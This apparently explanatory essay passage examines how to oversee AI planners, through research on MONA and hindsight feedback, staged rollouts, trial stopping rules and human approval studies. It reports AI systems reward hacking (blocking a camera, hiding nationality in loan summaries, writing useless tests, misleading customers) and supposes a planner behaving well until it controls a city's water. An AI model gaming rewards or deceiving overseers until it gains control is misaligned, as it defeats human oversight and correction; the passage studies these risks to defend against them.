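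The last environment is a game on a four-by-four grid, where a program has to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. The program can cheat by blocking the camera with one box, then pushing both into the hole. Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the program optimized. With a horizon of one step and accurate approval, it pushed a single box into the hole as intended. As the horizon grew, it became more likely to block the camera. When they started MONA training from a program that always cheated, it stopped cheating, so the method can also undo cheating that a program has already learned.

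When the team added random errors to the approval, the program needed a longer horizon to perform well, and a longer horizon made cheating more likely. The team could still usually find a setting where the program did the job without cheating, but they had to know what the cheating looked like to find it.

### From predicted to observed outcomes

An overseer might try to improve forecasts by looking at what happens next. Farquhar and colleagues tested one way of doing this in the loan environment, and reward hacking came back even though the training was still myopic. They gave the trained model's summary to a separate, fixed model, which made the loan decision, and used the score of that decision as the approval reward for the summary. The trained model learned to write summaries that led the other model to decide by nationality.

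The paper ranks six ways of producing approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe. For a step proposed by the city's planner, they would look like this:

1. The panel predicts whether the step would help if its own engineers carried out the rest of the plan.
2. The panel predicts how useful the step will be if the planner carries on, without seeing what the planner does.
3. The panel asks a stronger forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen.
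4. The engineers finish the plan themselves, in an accurate simulation or in reality, and the panel scores the step by the result.
5. The planner finishes the plan in a simulation, and the panel scores the step by the result.
6. The planner finishes the plan in the real city, and the panel scores the step by the result, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

Farquhar and colleagues expect that it will often be right for the overseer to predict how useful an action will be if the planner carries on, and their main experiments used this kind of approval. Requiring that the engineers could finish a plan themselves would rule out too many plans, because people can often recognise a good plan that they could not carry out.

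Prediction markets are a less obvious danger because the traders have not seen the result either. But they bet on what the score will be, whether or not it is deserved. In the loan example, traders might notice that a summary revealed the applicant's nationality and predict a high reward without explaining why. The overseer would then approve a hack without understanding it. Farquhar and colleagues listed prediction markets among the acceptable sources of approval in their first blog post about the method. A follow-up post by the team, *MONA three month later*, rules out any highly accurate simulator of the future, such as a prediction market. Approval should reward a route to a good result only if a trusted person can understand it.

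RLHS comes closest to the fourth item. A simulated customer reads the chatbot's advice and acts on it, and the judge scores the advice after seeing the result. Training therefore rewards the chatbot for steering the customer towards whatever will score well, which is useful if the score is right and harmful if it is wrong.

The rule against observed results has exceptions. In the discussion below the first blog post, one of MONA's authors recommended that the overseer of a computer-using agent should see the immediate effect of each action, such as the page that opens after a click. This would prevent many silly mistakes and seemed safe to him. Whether it is safe depends on how much a single action includes. A click shows its effect at once and can rarely do much harm. But "change the chemical and report back in a year" is also a single action, and its immediate effect would include almost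 everything that MONA is supposed to keep out.

### Supervising the process

The idea of judging how a system works rather than what it achieves is older than MONA. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, 2022) places AI systems on a spectrum from process-based to outcome-based. Process-based systems split a task into parts that people understand and receive feedback on each step of reasoning. Developers tune outcome-based systems as a whole, according to the final result.

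Stuhlmüller and Byun give two reasons for training AI systems on their reasoning process rather than on outcomes. First, long-range forecasting, policy decisions and theoretical research offer few results to learn from, so systems for these tasks must learn from judgments of their reasoning. Second, as systems become more capable, those trained on outcomes will eventually find ways to game the outcome measures. They also expect developers to feel strong pressure to train on outcomes, because tuning a whole system for a single measure nearly always improves that measure. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained as a whole replaced the carefully structured systems that came first.

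Early experiments used mathematics, where both kinds of feedback are available. Uesato and colleagues compared them on word problems in 2022. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reported that models performed better when trained with feedback on each step of a solution than with feedback on the final answer alone. OpenAI also saw a safety benefit, because feedback on each step directly rewards reasoning that people endorse.

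Theory gives less reason to expect that step-by-step feedback generally improves performance. The main theorem in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) shows that if the data cover the relevant kinds of attempts well enough, learning from outcomes takes no more data than learning from feedback on each step, apart from factors that grow moderately with the number of steps. This weakens the case for paying people to label every step merely to make learning efficient. The worry about gaming remains, because a system can learn efficiently from a score that is wrong.

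Feedback on each step isn't enough to prevent gaming either. The programming model in the experiment by Farquhar and colleagues got a separate reward for its tests, but with ordinary training it still learned to write useless ones. A system trained this way learns to produce steps that both look good and lead to a high final score. MONA also requires that rewards for later steps don't count towards earlier ones, which was the only difference from ordinary training in the main experiments.

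### Objections to approval without results

In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes traces the idea to Paul Christiano, whose version he learned of through Holden Karnofsky. A MONA author has agreed that MONA is the same idea. Byrnes is somewhat sceptical, and warns that comparing the method to managing an employee makes it sound more familiar than it is. He had never heard of a manager who worked this way. Managers normally find out how a decision turned out and treat the employee accordingly, so experience with human organisations is little evidence of whether the method would produce competent work. Byrnes also stresses that Karnofsky's version is not meant to be a complete solution to AI safety, and that it relies on cutting the AI system off from the world while it thinks.

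Another objection is that a planner will learn to please its overseer and stop being useful. A commenter on the first MONA post raised this, imagining an agent that operates a computer while other models debate each action. One author, assuming that such an agent would be less capable than a person, replied that it might be somewhat inefficient but would probably not be useless. In the author's example, if the agent opened a restaurant's menu when it should have clicked "Book", the overseer might approve by mistake, but would see the history at the next step and approve going back. Another participant argued that it is easier to fool a person about the result of a project lasting weeks than about a single step. Both replies are persuasive for booking a table, but weaker for an action the overseer can't judge even with time and help, such as the choice of a new water treatment.

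Richard Ngo raised a different problem in a 2020 essay against myopic training. A capable system may reason about its own goals within a single step and choose an action that commits its future self to them. Myopic training does not reward this reasoning, but might still select for it if systems that perform well in other respects also think this way. Farquhar and colleagues accept this as a reasonable concern. The overseer might also approve every step of a harmful plan because each one looks best at the time.

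*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), a small follow-up, tests what happens when approval comes from an imperfect source. Heath first used the original team's published data to confirm the contrast in the box-pushing game. A program trained the ordinary way blocked the camera in 91.5 percent of cases, while one trained with MONA never did. He then replaced the perfect approval with simple learned models that estimated whether an action belonged to intended or cheating behaviour. The best of these programs never cheated, but it did the job as intended only 11.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent under perfect approval.

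This could mean that imperfect approval keeps MONA safe while making it much less capable, but the experiment can't establish that. Heath trained his programs for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most settings only once. He points out that a program that mostly fails has little opportunity to cheat. With longer training, it might become competent or begin to exploit the learned approval.

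MONA has a drawback even when the overseer is good. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a system trained this way will not learn excellent strategies that make no sense to the overseer, and that AlphaGo's move 37 would have been difficult or impossible to reach. They advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they considered too weak to need it. Cheating by AI agents has become a more pressing problem since then, but the choice is still awkward for a developer, because giving up the full reward lowers a score that everyone watches in order to prevent hacks that nobody can see. Only a trustworthy test kept out of training, like the separate set of programming tests, would show that the lower-scoring system was better.

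### Which errors training will exploit

Each paper comes close to testing the other's method. In Liang and colleagues' shopping experiments, the ordinary feedback rewarded chatbots for what customers expected. *MONA three month later* describes this kind of training as quite similar to MONA and safer than optimizing over a long horizon, yet it produced chatbots that misled customers. In the loan experiment, scoring a summary by the decision it led to, which resembles RLHS, brought back multi-step hacking.

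Farquhar and colleagues reply to Liang and colleagues that flattery is a single-step hack, and that it would be safer to keep foresight feedback and help overseers catch such hacks. This is convincing for the shopping chatbot, whose customers rated it without seeing the list of features. An overseer with the list would have noticed that the television wasn't 8K and marked the answer down before anyone bought it. Their approach doesn't help where no such list exists, as with the effect of a new chemical on old pipes.

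The loan result is also less damaging to RLHS than it first appears. Hacking returned because the score for loan decisions was wrong by design, since it rewarded decisions that followed nationality. Hindsight feedback passes on whatever the outcome score contains, so it worked in the shopping experiments, where the score matched what customers wanted.

For a single decision, it makes sense to rely on the forecast or the measurement, whichever has the smaller error. Training makes the choice harder because it searches for plans that score well, and a plan can score well because the error in its favour is large. Either method may be accurate for ordinary plans but badly wrong for the plans that training finds. The choice therefore depends on which errors the planner can influence. A persuasive planner can influence an overseer's expectations, and one that acts over a long period in the real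 world may be able to influence the measurements.

RLHS is better suited to advice whose results arrive soon, are easy to check and lie outside the system's control. MONA is better suited to a planner that can affect the measurements or the definition of success, provided someone can understand its steps. The experiments on these methods don't support using either one for a planner that affects both and proposes steps no one can evaluate.

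### Using results to train forecasts

Observed outcomes can also improve a model's foresight. As the last section described, Wen and colleagues trained a model on thousands of past research results until it could predict new ones better than experts. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to the planner itself, which learns from finished attempts what it could have anticipated.

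Before attempting a task, the model predicts what might go wrong, using only the task description and other information available at the start. After the attempt, a frozen copy of the same model receives the record of the attempt, the correct answer and, where available, a note on the error. For each word of the original forecast, the copy assigns probabilities to the possible next words. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's by reducing the average of D(p_hind ‖ p_fore), which measures how far the copy's probabilities (p_hind) differ from the model's (p_fore). The model can also learn from successful attempts, by predicting what knowledge the task will require.

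The forecasting exercise solves a practical problem in outcome-based training. A common method makes several attempts at the same task and credits each one by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. If every attempt fails, the rewards are all equal and the model learns nothing, even though the failures may contain a lot of information. In one experiment with a small model, every attempt failed in 98 percent of groups. The final success rate was 0 percent with ordinary outcome-based training and 60.6 percent with the forecasting exercise added.

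Zhang and colleagues also added the exercise to three existing training methods and tested the results on mathematics, programming, web search and tasks in simulated environments. With the most common method, average accuracy in mathematics rose from 46.2 to 56.3 percent for one model and from 55.1 to 64.6 percent for a larger one. The biggest gain on any test was 24.2 percentage points, but a few scores fell, including one on a shopping task by 3.6 points. The models improved because they learned to predict pitfalls, although they don't have to write out their predictions when doing a task.

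The method does not settle the dispute between RLHS and MONA. It supplements outcome-based rewards without replacing them, so a planner would still have the same reasons to game its scores. The planner also makes the forecasts itself. A reviewer could ask to see them before approving a plan, and a list of likely pitfalls would have helped the readers who overlooked missing comparisons in the AI-written research proposals. But the planner learned to make those forecasts on tasks whose answers a program could check, and the city would want to know about pitfalls in a task without such answers.

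Using such a forecaster to supply MONA's approval rewards would bring back the problem with prediction markets. If the forecaster were trained on readings from taps that samplers had flushed beforehand, it would learn to predict low readings for treatments that leave lead in the water. The panel would then be basing its approvals indirectly on recorded outcomes, even though it had not looked at any.

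## Carrying out a plan in stages with checkpoints

RLHS and MONA use judgments about a planner's actions to change how it acts in future. A reviewer can also use results to control a plan that is already under way, by splitting it into stages and deciding at a checkpoint after each one whether to continue. For each checkpoint, the reviewer has to settle how much the stage puts at risk, what to measure, how long to wait, which result stops the plan, and who decides.

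For the city's cheaper water treatment, a staged plan might look like this:

| Stage | Who drinks the water | What the panel measures | Wait | What stops the plan | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test rig made of old lead pipes | Nobody | Lead, compared with a twin rig on the old chemical | 6 months | Clearly more lead than in the twin rig | The utility's engineers |
| One district with its own supply | 300 households | Lead at 60 kitchen taps, compared with a similar district | 9 months | Average lead 2 parts per billion above the other district's | The engineers and the health department, either of which can stop it |
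| A quarter of the city | 25,000 households | Lead at 400 taps, and in children's blood | 12 months | The same limit, or any rise in blood lead | The health department |
| The whole city | 100,000 households | The same, every season | No end date | The same | The health department |

These choices involve trade-offs. A district of new houses would be the safest place to start, but it has no lead pipes, so the panel could learn little about the old town from good readings there. The panel would learn most in the districts where residents face the greatest risk. Waiting longer gives corrosion time to appear, but it also delays the savings the plan was meant to produce.

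The panel should write down the stopping rule before the stage begins. After a year of lower bills, the city will have spent the savings, and its officials will have a reason to explain away a bad reading. The rule also has to cover missing results, including whether to keep adding the new chemical if a laboratory loses the samples. The city must still have safe water after stopping, which it may not if the utility has sold the equipment for the old treatment.

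### Planning far ahead and acting one step at a time

Engineers who run refineries and chemical plants have used a similar routine since the 1970s. In *receding-horizon control*, also called model predictive control, a computer repeats four steps:

1. Measure the present state of the system, xₜ.
2. Using a model that predicts each state from the last state and action, xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ), find the sequence of N actions, uₜ to uₜ₊ₙ₋₁ with n = N, that has the lowest total predicted cost.
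3. Carry out only the first action, uₜ.
4. Measure the new state, and plan N steps ahead from there.

Suppose a computer controls the pumps that fill a city's storage tank, and always plans 24 hours ahead. The tank currently contains 40 units of water. The computer predicts that people will use 10 units in the next hour and pumps in 15, which should leave 45. People actually use 14, so the tank ends the hour at 41. The computer discards the other 23 hours of its plan and makes a new 24-hour plan that starts from 41.

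Because the computer looks far ahead, it won't save electricity now if that would leave the tank empty at breakfast time. Hourly measurements keep its forecast errors from piling up. Engineers often require each plan to end in a state from which the system can safely continue, because otherwise the cheapest first step might leave it with no safe way to proceed. The water panel could apply the same rule by refusing any stage after which the city could not safely stop.

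The routine works well for tanks because the water level responds within minutes and the model includes everything that matters. If the model leaves out corrosion, each hourly plan will leave it out too. Replanning also makes more work for a reviewer. If the city's planner revises its proposal after each stage, the panel can't just check that the old plan is on course, because the next stage may involve a different dose or district.

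### How often to look at the results

Doctors who run a large clinical trial have to decide along the way whether to continue it. Stopping early can spare patients a harmful treatment or bring a good one to everybody sooner. But early results vary widely, and somebody who checks them often enough will eventually see results that make the treatment look better than it is.

Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, illustrate this by simulating a trial of a treatment that does nothing, so patients in both groups had a 30 percent chance of success. When each group had 143 patients, one group had 45 successes and the other 29. That gap passes the usual statistical test, which accepts a difference as real if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5 percent of the time. At the end of the trial the gap was still 16 patients, but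 the groups had grown so much that it was only 4.5 percentage points and easily explained by chance.

A useless treatment passes this test 5 percent of the time if the doctors look once, at the end. The statistician Peter Armitage and his colleagues calculated in 1969 that the false-alarm rate rises to about 14 percent if the doctors look five times at equal intervals and stop at the first pass. Five separate trials would give a higher rate, 1 − 0.95⁵ or about 23 percent, because they would not share patients, whereas each look includes all the patients from earlier looks. The correlation between the test results at look j and a later look k is √(j/k), or 0.89 for the fourth and fifth looks, so the fifth result is usually close to the fourth. Simulations in *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* show the same inflation, with false-alarm rates above 8 percent for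 two looks and 11 percent for four.

Statisticians correct for this with *stopping boundaries*, which demand stronger evidence at each look so that the total risk of a false alarm returns to about 5 percent. Three common boundaries for five looks set these thresholds, where a smaller number demands stronger evidence:

| Look | Pocock | Peto | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.000005 |
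| 2 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Pocock's boundary makes it easiest for the doctors to stop at the first look, but a p-value of 0.03 at the end would no longer count as significant. O'Brien and Fleming's boundary makes an early stop nearly impossible and leaves the final test almost unchanged.

A trial in Brazil tested whether removing blood clots mechanically helps stroke patients. The investigators planned to enroll 690 patients and first checked the results after 174 had completed 90 days of follow-up. The p-value was 0.004, below their threshold of 0.0125 for that check, so they stopped enrolling. The estimated benefit hardly changed when they included everyone who had joined by then. Investigators can also stop a trial because it is unlikely to show a benefit. A trial of intensive blood sugar control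 after a stroke stopped with 1,151 of a planned 1,400 patients, when 20.5 percent were doing well on the new treatment and 21.6 percent on the standard one.

Ciolino and colleagues advise doctors to fix the rules before the trial starts and to have an outside board review the interim results. They also want the board to treat a boundary as guidance, because its members may know things about the trial that the test doesn't capture.

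The water panel should require strong evidence to expand the plan and much less to stop it. If it tests every month and expands the first time lead looks acceptable, sooner or later it will expand because of a reading that was low by chance. Stopping should require less evidence because a false alarm costs the city some months of savings, while a missed rise in lead harms children. An O'Brien–Fleming boundary would be a bad rule for stopping here, since it would keep the new chemical in use after the first reading unless that reading was disastrous.

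### A release without stages

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent out a small file describing new kinds of attack for the software to detect, and computers that loaded it crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later. By then it had affected 8.5 million machines, and the disruption to air travel, health care and business lasted for days, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike Exec*. Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had already crashed.

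CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company released new versions of the program itself in stages, first to its own machines, then to early adopters and then to everyone. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Files describing new attacks skipped these safeguards because they had to go out quickly. The company was sending 10 to 12 of them a day and regarded them as data, not code. The crash happened as soon as the program used the new file, so even a short trial on a few thousand machines would probably have revealed it.

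According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), each new file must now pass a test on a small group of machines before it goes to progressively larger "rings." After each step, the company waits, collects data on crashes, false detections and performance, and withdraws the file if it finds a problem. It also repaired the faulty code and added the tests that would have exposed the fault. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) adds that customers can now keep their machines on a particular version of these files, or update critical machines more slowly than test machines. The software also detects when a computer is crashing repeatedly and restarts it in a safe mode.

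Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had two global outages in November and December 2025 and came to much the same remedy. It too had been releasing software gradually while sending configuration changes to its whole network at once. Both companies had good procedures but exempted the wrong category of change from them. A city could make this mistake by staging the switch to a new chemical but letting the planner adjust the dose at any time.

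Cloudflare now sends some changes to its free customers first and moves more slowly with its most critical services. This is sensible engineering, but it puts more of the risk on people who pay nothing. The city would also have to decide openly who should bear more of the risk, because it would be testing the water on residents of the first district before anyone else.

### Popper, Lindblom and changes that come whole

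The philosopher Karl Popper argued for small steps in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) and *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), against people who wanted to redesign whole societies from a blueprint. He recommended "piecemeal engineering", in which reformers change one institution at a time, compare the results with what they expected, and correct their mistakes. A reformer who changes everything at once cannot tell which change caused which result, and so learns little even from a complete record. Popper also expected the leaders of a grand plan to stop listening to complaints, because every large upheaval produces so many. Officials can do this without a grand plan, as those in Flint did when they dismissed residents' complaints about their water.

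The political scientist Charles Lindblom thought that officials already worked in small steps and were often right to. In "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959), he argues that nobody facing a complicated problem can follow the textbook method of ranking all the relevant values, listing every option and predicting everything that would follow from each. Officials instead compare a few options that differ only slightly from what they do now. This spares them most of the predicting, because they can ignore whatever stays the same, and similar steps in the past suggest what the next one will do. They can usually correct a mistake with another small step.

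Some changes work or fail only as a whole. Sweden moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right overnight in September 1967. Trying this with a tenth of the drivers would have killed people without showing how the finished scheme would work. Paul Schulman made a similar objection in 1975, using the American space programme to argue that spending half of what a Moon landing costs does not achieve half the result. Stages can also make a good plan look useless. Vaccinating 5 percent of a town may hardly slow an infection that would die out if 90 percent were immune.

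Lindblom admitted that muddling through can miss excellent policies because no chain of small steps leads to them. Yehezkel Dror argued in 1964 that it suits places where present policy is tolerable and past experience still applies. Neither condition is safe to assume when an AI system proposes something that nobody has tried. If a small, self-contained place is available, the reviewer can sometimes get round the problem by testing the whole change there instead of in part of a larger place, as when an island changes its side of the road before the mainland does.

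### What has to carry over to the next stage

When the panel approves the third stage because the second went well, it is making a forecast. Let s₁ be the true result of the stage just finished, m₁ what the panel measured, and s₂ what the next stage will bring. If the panel expects the next stage to look like the last one, its error is:

m₁ − s₂ = (m₁ − s₁) + (s₁ − s₂)

The first bracket is measurement error, and the second is forecasting error, which better sampling does not reduce. If the trial district truly has 5 parts per billion of lead, its samples test at 4, and a quarter of the city will have 11, the panel is wrong by 7, with 1 coming from measurement and 6 from forecasting.

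This forecast is usually easier than the original one, because the panel now knows how the new water behaves in some real pipes. It can still be badly wrong, as it was at CrowdStrike. The faulty update relied on a feature that the company had already used in four successful releases, and CrowdStrike lists those successes among its reasons for sending out the update. The feature's definition specified 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. In tests and in all four earlier releases, the setting for the twenty-first was "accept anything", so the program never tried to read it. The July update was the first to require a specific value, which made the program try to read the missing input. More releases like the first four would also have succeeded without revealing the fault.

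Size alone can change a plan's results. A navigation app can save one driver ten minutes by sending him down a quiet side street, but if it sends everyone there, it creates a traffic jam. In the city, waste from the new treatment may be harmless to the river when it comes from one district but harmful when it comes from all of them. Expanding the plan gradually helps, since problems that grow with size should show up while they are still small. But the last stage is still large. If each stage reaches about three times as many households as the one before, roughly two thirds of the city changes over in the final stage.

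Thresholds are harder to catch at checkpoints, because the results may look normal until one is crossed. The mineral film inside an old pipe could thin for months while the readings at the tap stay flat, and then break up and release lead. The panel would do better to occasionally cut out a short piece of pipe and measure the film. But it will only think of this if it knows about the film, and it won't learn that from a longer series of good tap readings.

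The planner may also behave differently once the stakes rise. A con artist may repay several small loans promptly to get a large one. Suppose the panel thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that its planner will act well only until it controls the whole city's water. Such a planner and an honest one of equal skill are equally likely to produce good results in the early stages. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of those two likelihoods, which is 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 9 however many small stages succeed. Even a planner that intends no deceit may handle a large project differently if it was trained only on small ones.

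Smaller steps don't solve this problem, since the planner can see from the schedule which stage gives it the most control. The panel could limit how much control any single stage gives the planner, but then it could never let the planner run the whole city. The panel could also stop relying on one system to propose the plan, carry it out and report on it.

### Dividing the work among several systems

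Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, proposes such a division in his Open Agency Model. Some models produce a variety of plans, others criticise and compare them, and people choose one with the models' help. Separate agents then carry out the chosen plan in increments, each with a limited task, a budget and a schedule. Independent systems monitor the results, and their findings guide the next revision of the plan.

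Drexler intends this arrangement for projects such as building a factory or developing a drug, which take time and many skills. He sees less need for it in driving or board games, where one system has to react fast. The plan must be a document that other systems can act on, so a critic can reject a plan that its author explains badly. The work does not require any single system to hold a secret long-term plan, and he expects this to make failures less catastrophic even if each system is only roughly reliable.

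In the city's case, the system that proposed the chemical would neither set the pumps nor read the lead samples. It would have less opportunity to behave well until the last stage and then misbehave, because other agents would be doing the work by then. But this protection depends on the agents being independent, and Drexler says that the same kind of highly capable model could fill every role. Copies of one model may share a blind spot about lead solder, in which case the critic would miss the same problem as the planner, and the monitor wouldn't look for it. Drexler argues for the design but reports no experiment, so it isn't known how often this would happen.

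### People at the checkpoint

In most proposals, a person approves the next step, however the work is divided. Recent studies suggest that people supervising AI agents often approve steps they should have stopped.

The largest test comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers of the company's programming agent, which asked for permission before it ran commands. The researchers replaced one of these requests with a request to run a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automatic checker blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so real users may be more careful. The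 programmer Simon Willison still finds it credible that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but he points out that the checker let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands.

More effort doesn't always help, because a person can look carefully in the wrong place. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people build small programs with a coding agent. Some of the agent's programs contained a defect that the automatic tests missed, and the participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

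A visible failure made people more alert, but apparently not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came straight after a failed test, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the 11 tasks involved six people. If the effect is real, it is a problem for staged plans, because reviewers normally see a run of good stages before a bad one.

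Better displays have helped less than one might hope. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied a web-browsing agent that lists each of its actions. In their first study, people asked it how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer. The team then built an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Its 12 users found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had approached the task reasonably.

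Letting people edit the plan can make it worse. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested 248 people using an AI assistant for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill. Some could edit its plan, some could approve or correct each step, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. Editing lowered the average quality of all three plans that were sound to begin with, and improved only one of the three flawed plans. People also trusted the flawed plans nearly as readily as the sound ones. Approving each step produced a significant gain in only one task, planning a trip to Japan, where the share of correct results rose from 6 to 23 percent. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a very weak model by present standards, so its mistakes should have been easier to catch than those of a current planner.

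Supervision works in some settings. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents on websites that used tricks such as hidden terms or preselected options. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the trick when supervising the agent, often because they stopped it as soon as it did something unexpected. Stopping had little downside, and they knew what normal shopping looks like, whereas a panel watching a new chemical in old pipes doesn't know what is normal.

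How carefully people review a decision also seems to depend on what they are asked to approve. Anthropic found that users approved 97 percent of requests to run a single command but rejected 39 percent of the plans that the agent presented. This suggests that people engage with a decision when it is large enough to have an opinion about, though it doesn't prove that they judged the plans well, since there is more to dislike in a plan than in a command. The water panel's job would be closer to reviewing a plan, because it would meet only a few times in three years, with new results each time. Between meetings, the planner might adjust the pumps thousands of times. For those adjustments, fixed limits on the dose, which a simple program can enforce, would protect the city better than asking an engineer to approve each one.

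## How much a single outcome says about a plan

The water panel would see new results only a few times in three years, so it would be tempted to draw strong conclusions from each one. How much the panel can learn from a result depends on how often a bad plan would have produced the same result.

Someone who drives home drunk and arrives safely still made a bad decision. Suppose the city's new treatment has a 3 in 4 chance of saving $1 million and a 1 in 4 chance of doing $20 million of harm. The plan's worth, judged by what anyone could have known beforehand, is the average of the two:

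0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 20 = −$4.25 million

The plan is terrible, but three times out of four the panel would see a saving of $1 million and no harm. Even perfect measurement of the outcome wouldn't help, because harm avoided by luck isn't part of the outcome.

### Compared with what?

Judging a result also requires the counterfactual, which nobody observes and the panel can only estimate.

Suppose the average lead level in the trial district rises from 5 to 7 parts per billion after the switch. That looks bad for the new chemical. But the summer was hot, and warm water dissolves more lead. In a similar district that kept the old chemical, the level rose from 5 to 6.5. The panel can subtract one change from the other:

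(7 − 5) − (6.5 − 5) = 0.5

By this estimate, the chemical added half a part per billion and the weather caused the rest of the increase. The calculation assumes that the two districts would otherwise have changed by the same amount. A burst main in either one would make that assumption false. With dozens of districts, the panel could choose at random which ones switch, and the effects of such accidents would tend to cancel out.

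Once the whole city has switched, no district is left for comparison, so the panel has to estimate what the old chemical would have done that year. That estimate is also a prediction, and no later result can show whether it was right.

Even when the panel knows the total effect of a plan, it may not know how much each part contributed. Suppose the planner recommended both the cheap chemical and an inhibitor that protects the pipes. Counting savings and harm together, the chemical alone would be worth −4, the inhibitor alone −1 (because it costs money), and the two together +3. Removing the chemical would therefore lose the city 4, and removing the inhibitor would lose it 7. Those losses add up to 11, although the whole plan is worth only 3, because much of each part's benefit depends on the other part.

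The *Shapley value*, a standard way to divide the credit, averages what each part adds over every order in which the parts could be added. The chemical adds −4 if it comes first and +4 if it comes second, for an average of 0. The inhibitor adds −1 if it comes first and +7 if it comes second, for an average of 3. These shares do add up to 3, but calculating them requires the value of all four combinations, and the city tried only one new combination. A plan with 20 parts has more than a million combinations.

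Reinforcement learning has the same problem, called *credit assignment*, whenever a long series of actions leads to a single reward. It handles this through repetition. An action that contributed nothing will appear in both good and bad attempts, so its apparent credit averages out over thousands of attempts. A panel with only one city and one plan has no repeated attempts to average over.

### How many results it takes

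Suppose the city is choosing between two planners that look equally promising. One makes plans that succeed 60 percent of the time, and the other's succeed 50 percent of the time, but nobody knows which is which. The city tries a plan from one of them and it works. The probability that this is the better planner is now:

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.3 / 0.55 ≈ 0.55

One success has raised the panel's probability from 50 percent to about 55. Further results raise it slowly because some will be failures. Each success multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.5 and each failure by 0.4/0.5, so six successes in ten plans also leave the probability at about 55 percent. Sixty successes in 100 plans bring it to 88 percent.

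The panel could instead run a formal comparison of the two planners, with a 5 percent risk of seeing a difference where there is none and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. The number of plans it needs from each planner is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

The first bracket holds the constants for the two error rates, the second measures how much the results vary by chance, and the denominator is the square of the difference the panel wants to detect. A slightly more careful formula gives 388, or about 390 plans each. As in clinical trials, checking the results repeatedly along the way would require stricter thresholds. A developer can run 390 plans in a simulator in an afternoon, but a city that changes its water treatment once in ten years can't collect that many outcomes.

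Large differences show up much sooner. If one planner succeeded 90 percent of the time and the other 50 percent, about 20 plans from each would be enough to tell them apart. Sometimes a single result is enough. A stranger who opens a four-digit lock on the first try almost certainly knows the code, even if that seemed unlikely beforehand, because a guess would work only once in 10,000 tries.

Rare disasters are the hardest to judge from outcomes. Suppose a planner has completed 300 independent runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 1 percent. By the *rule of three*, n runs without a failure give 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 3/n, or 1 percent here.

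Three hundred clean runs offer little reassurance if a failure means poisoning a city. A planner that caused a disaster once in every 200 runs, on average, would still have a 22 percent chance of completing 300 runs without one. To show that the disaster rate is below one in a million, the panel would need about three million clean runs. The runs must also be independent. The 300 households in the trial district all drink the same water in the same year, from pipes of similar age, so for many purposes they count as one run.

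The panel can learn far more from a failure than from a success. Suppose a careful planner causes a disaster once in 10,000 plans and a careless one does so once in 100. If the panel initially considers it equally likely to have either planner, one success leaves the probability that it has the careless one at almost 50 percent, while one disaster raises it to 99 percent. Outcomes are therefore weak evidence that a planner is safe, and although they can be strong evidence that it is dangerous, the panel gets that evidence only after a disaster.

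### What knowing the result does to a reviewer

These calculations assume that the panel gives each result the right weight, but people tend to give results too much weight. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five experiments in which people judged decisions after learning the outcomes.

In the first study, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician recommended a bypass operation that would relieve a man's pain and add about five years to his life, but that kills 8 percent of patients. Students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched pairs, which differed only in their outcome, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the outcome was good. Seven of the eight students whom the researchers asked said that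 the outcome should not count, but their ratings still shifted with it.

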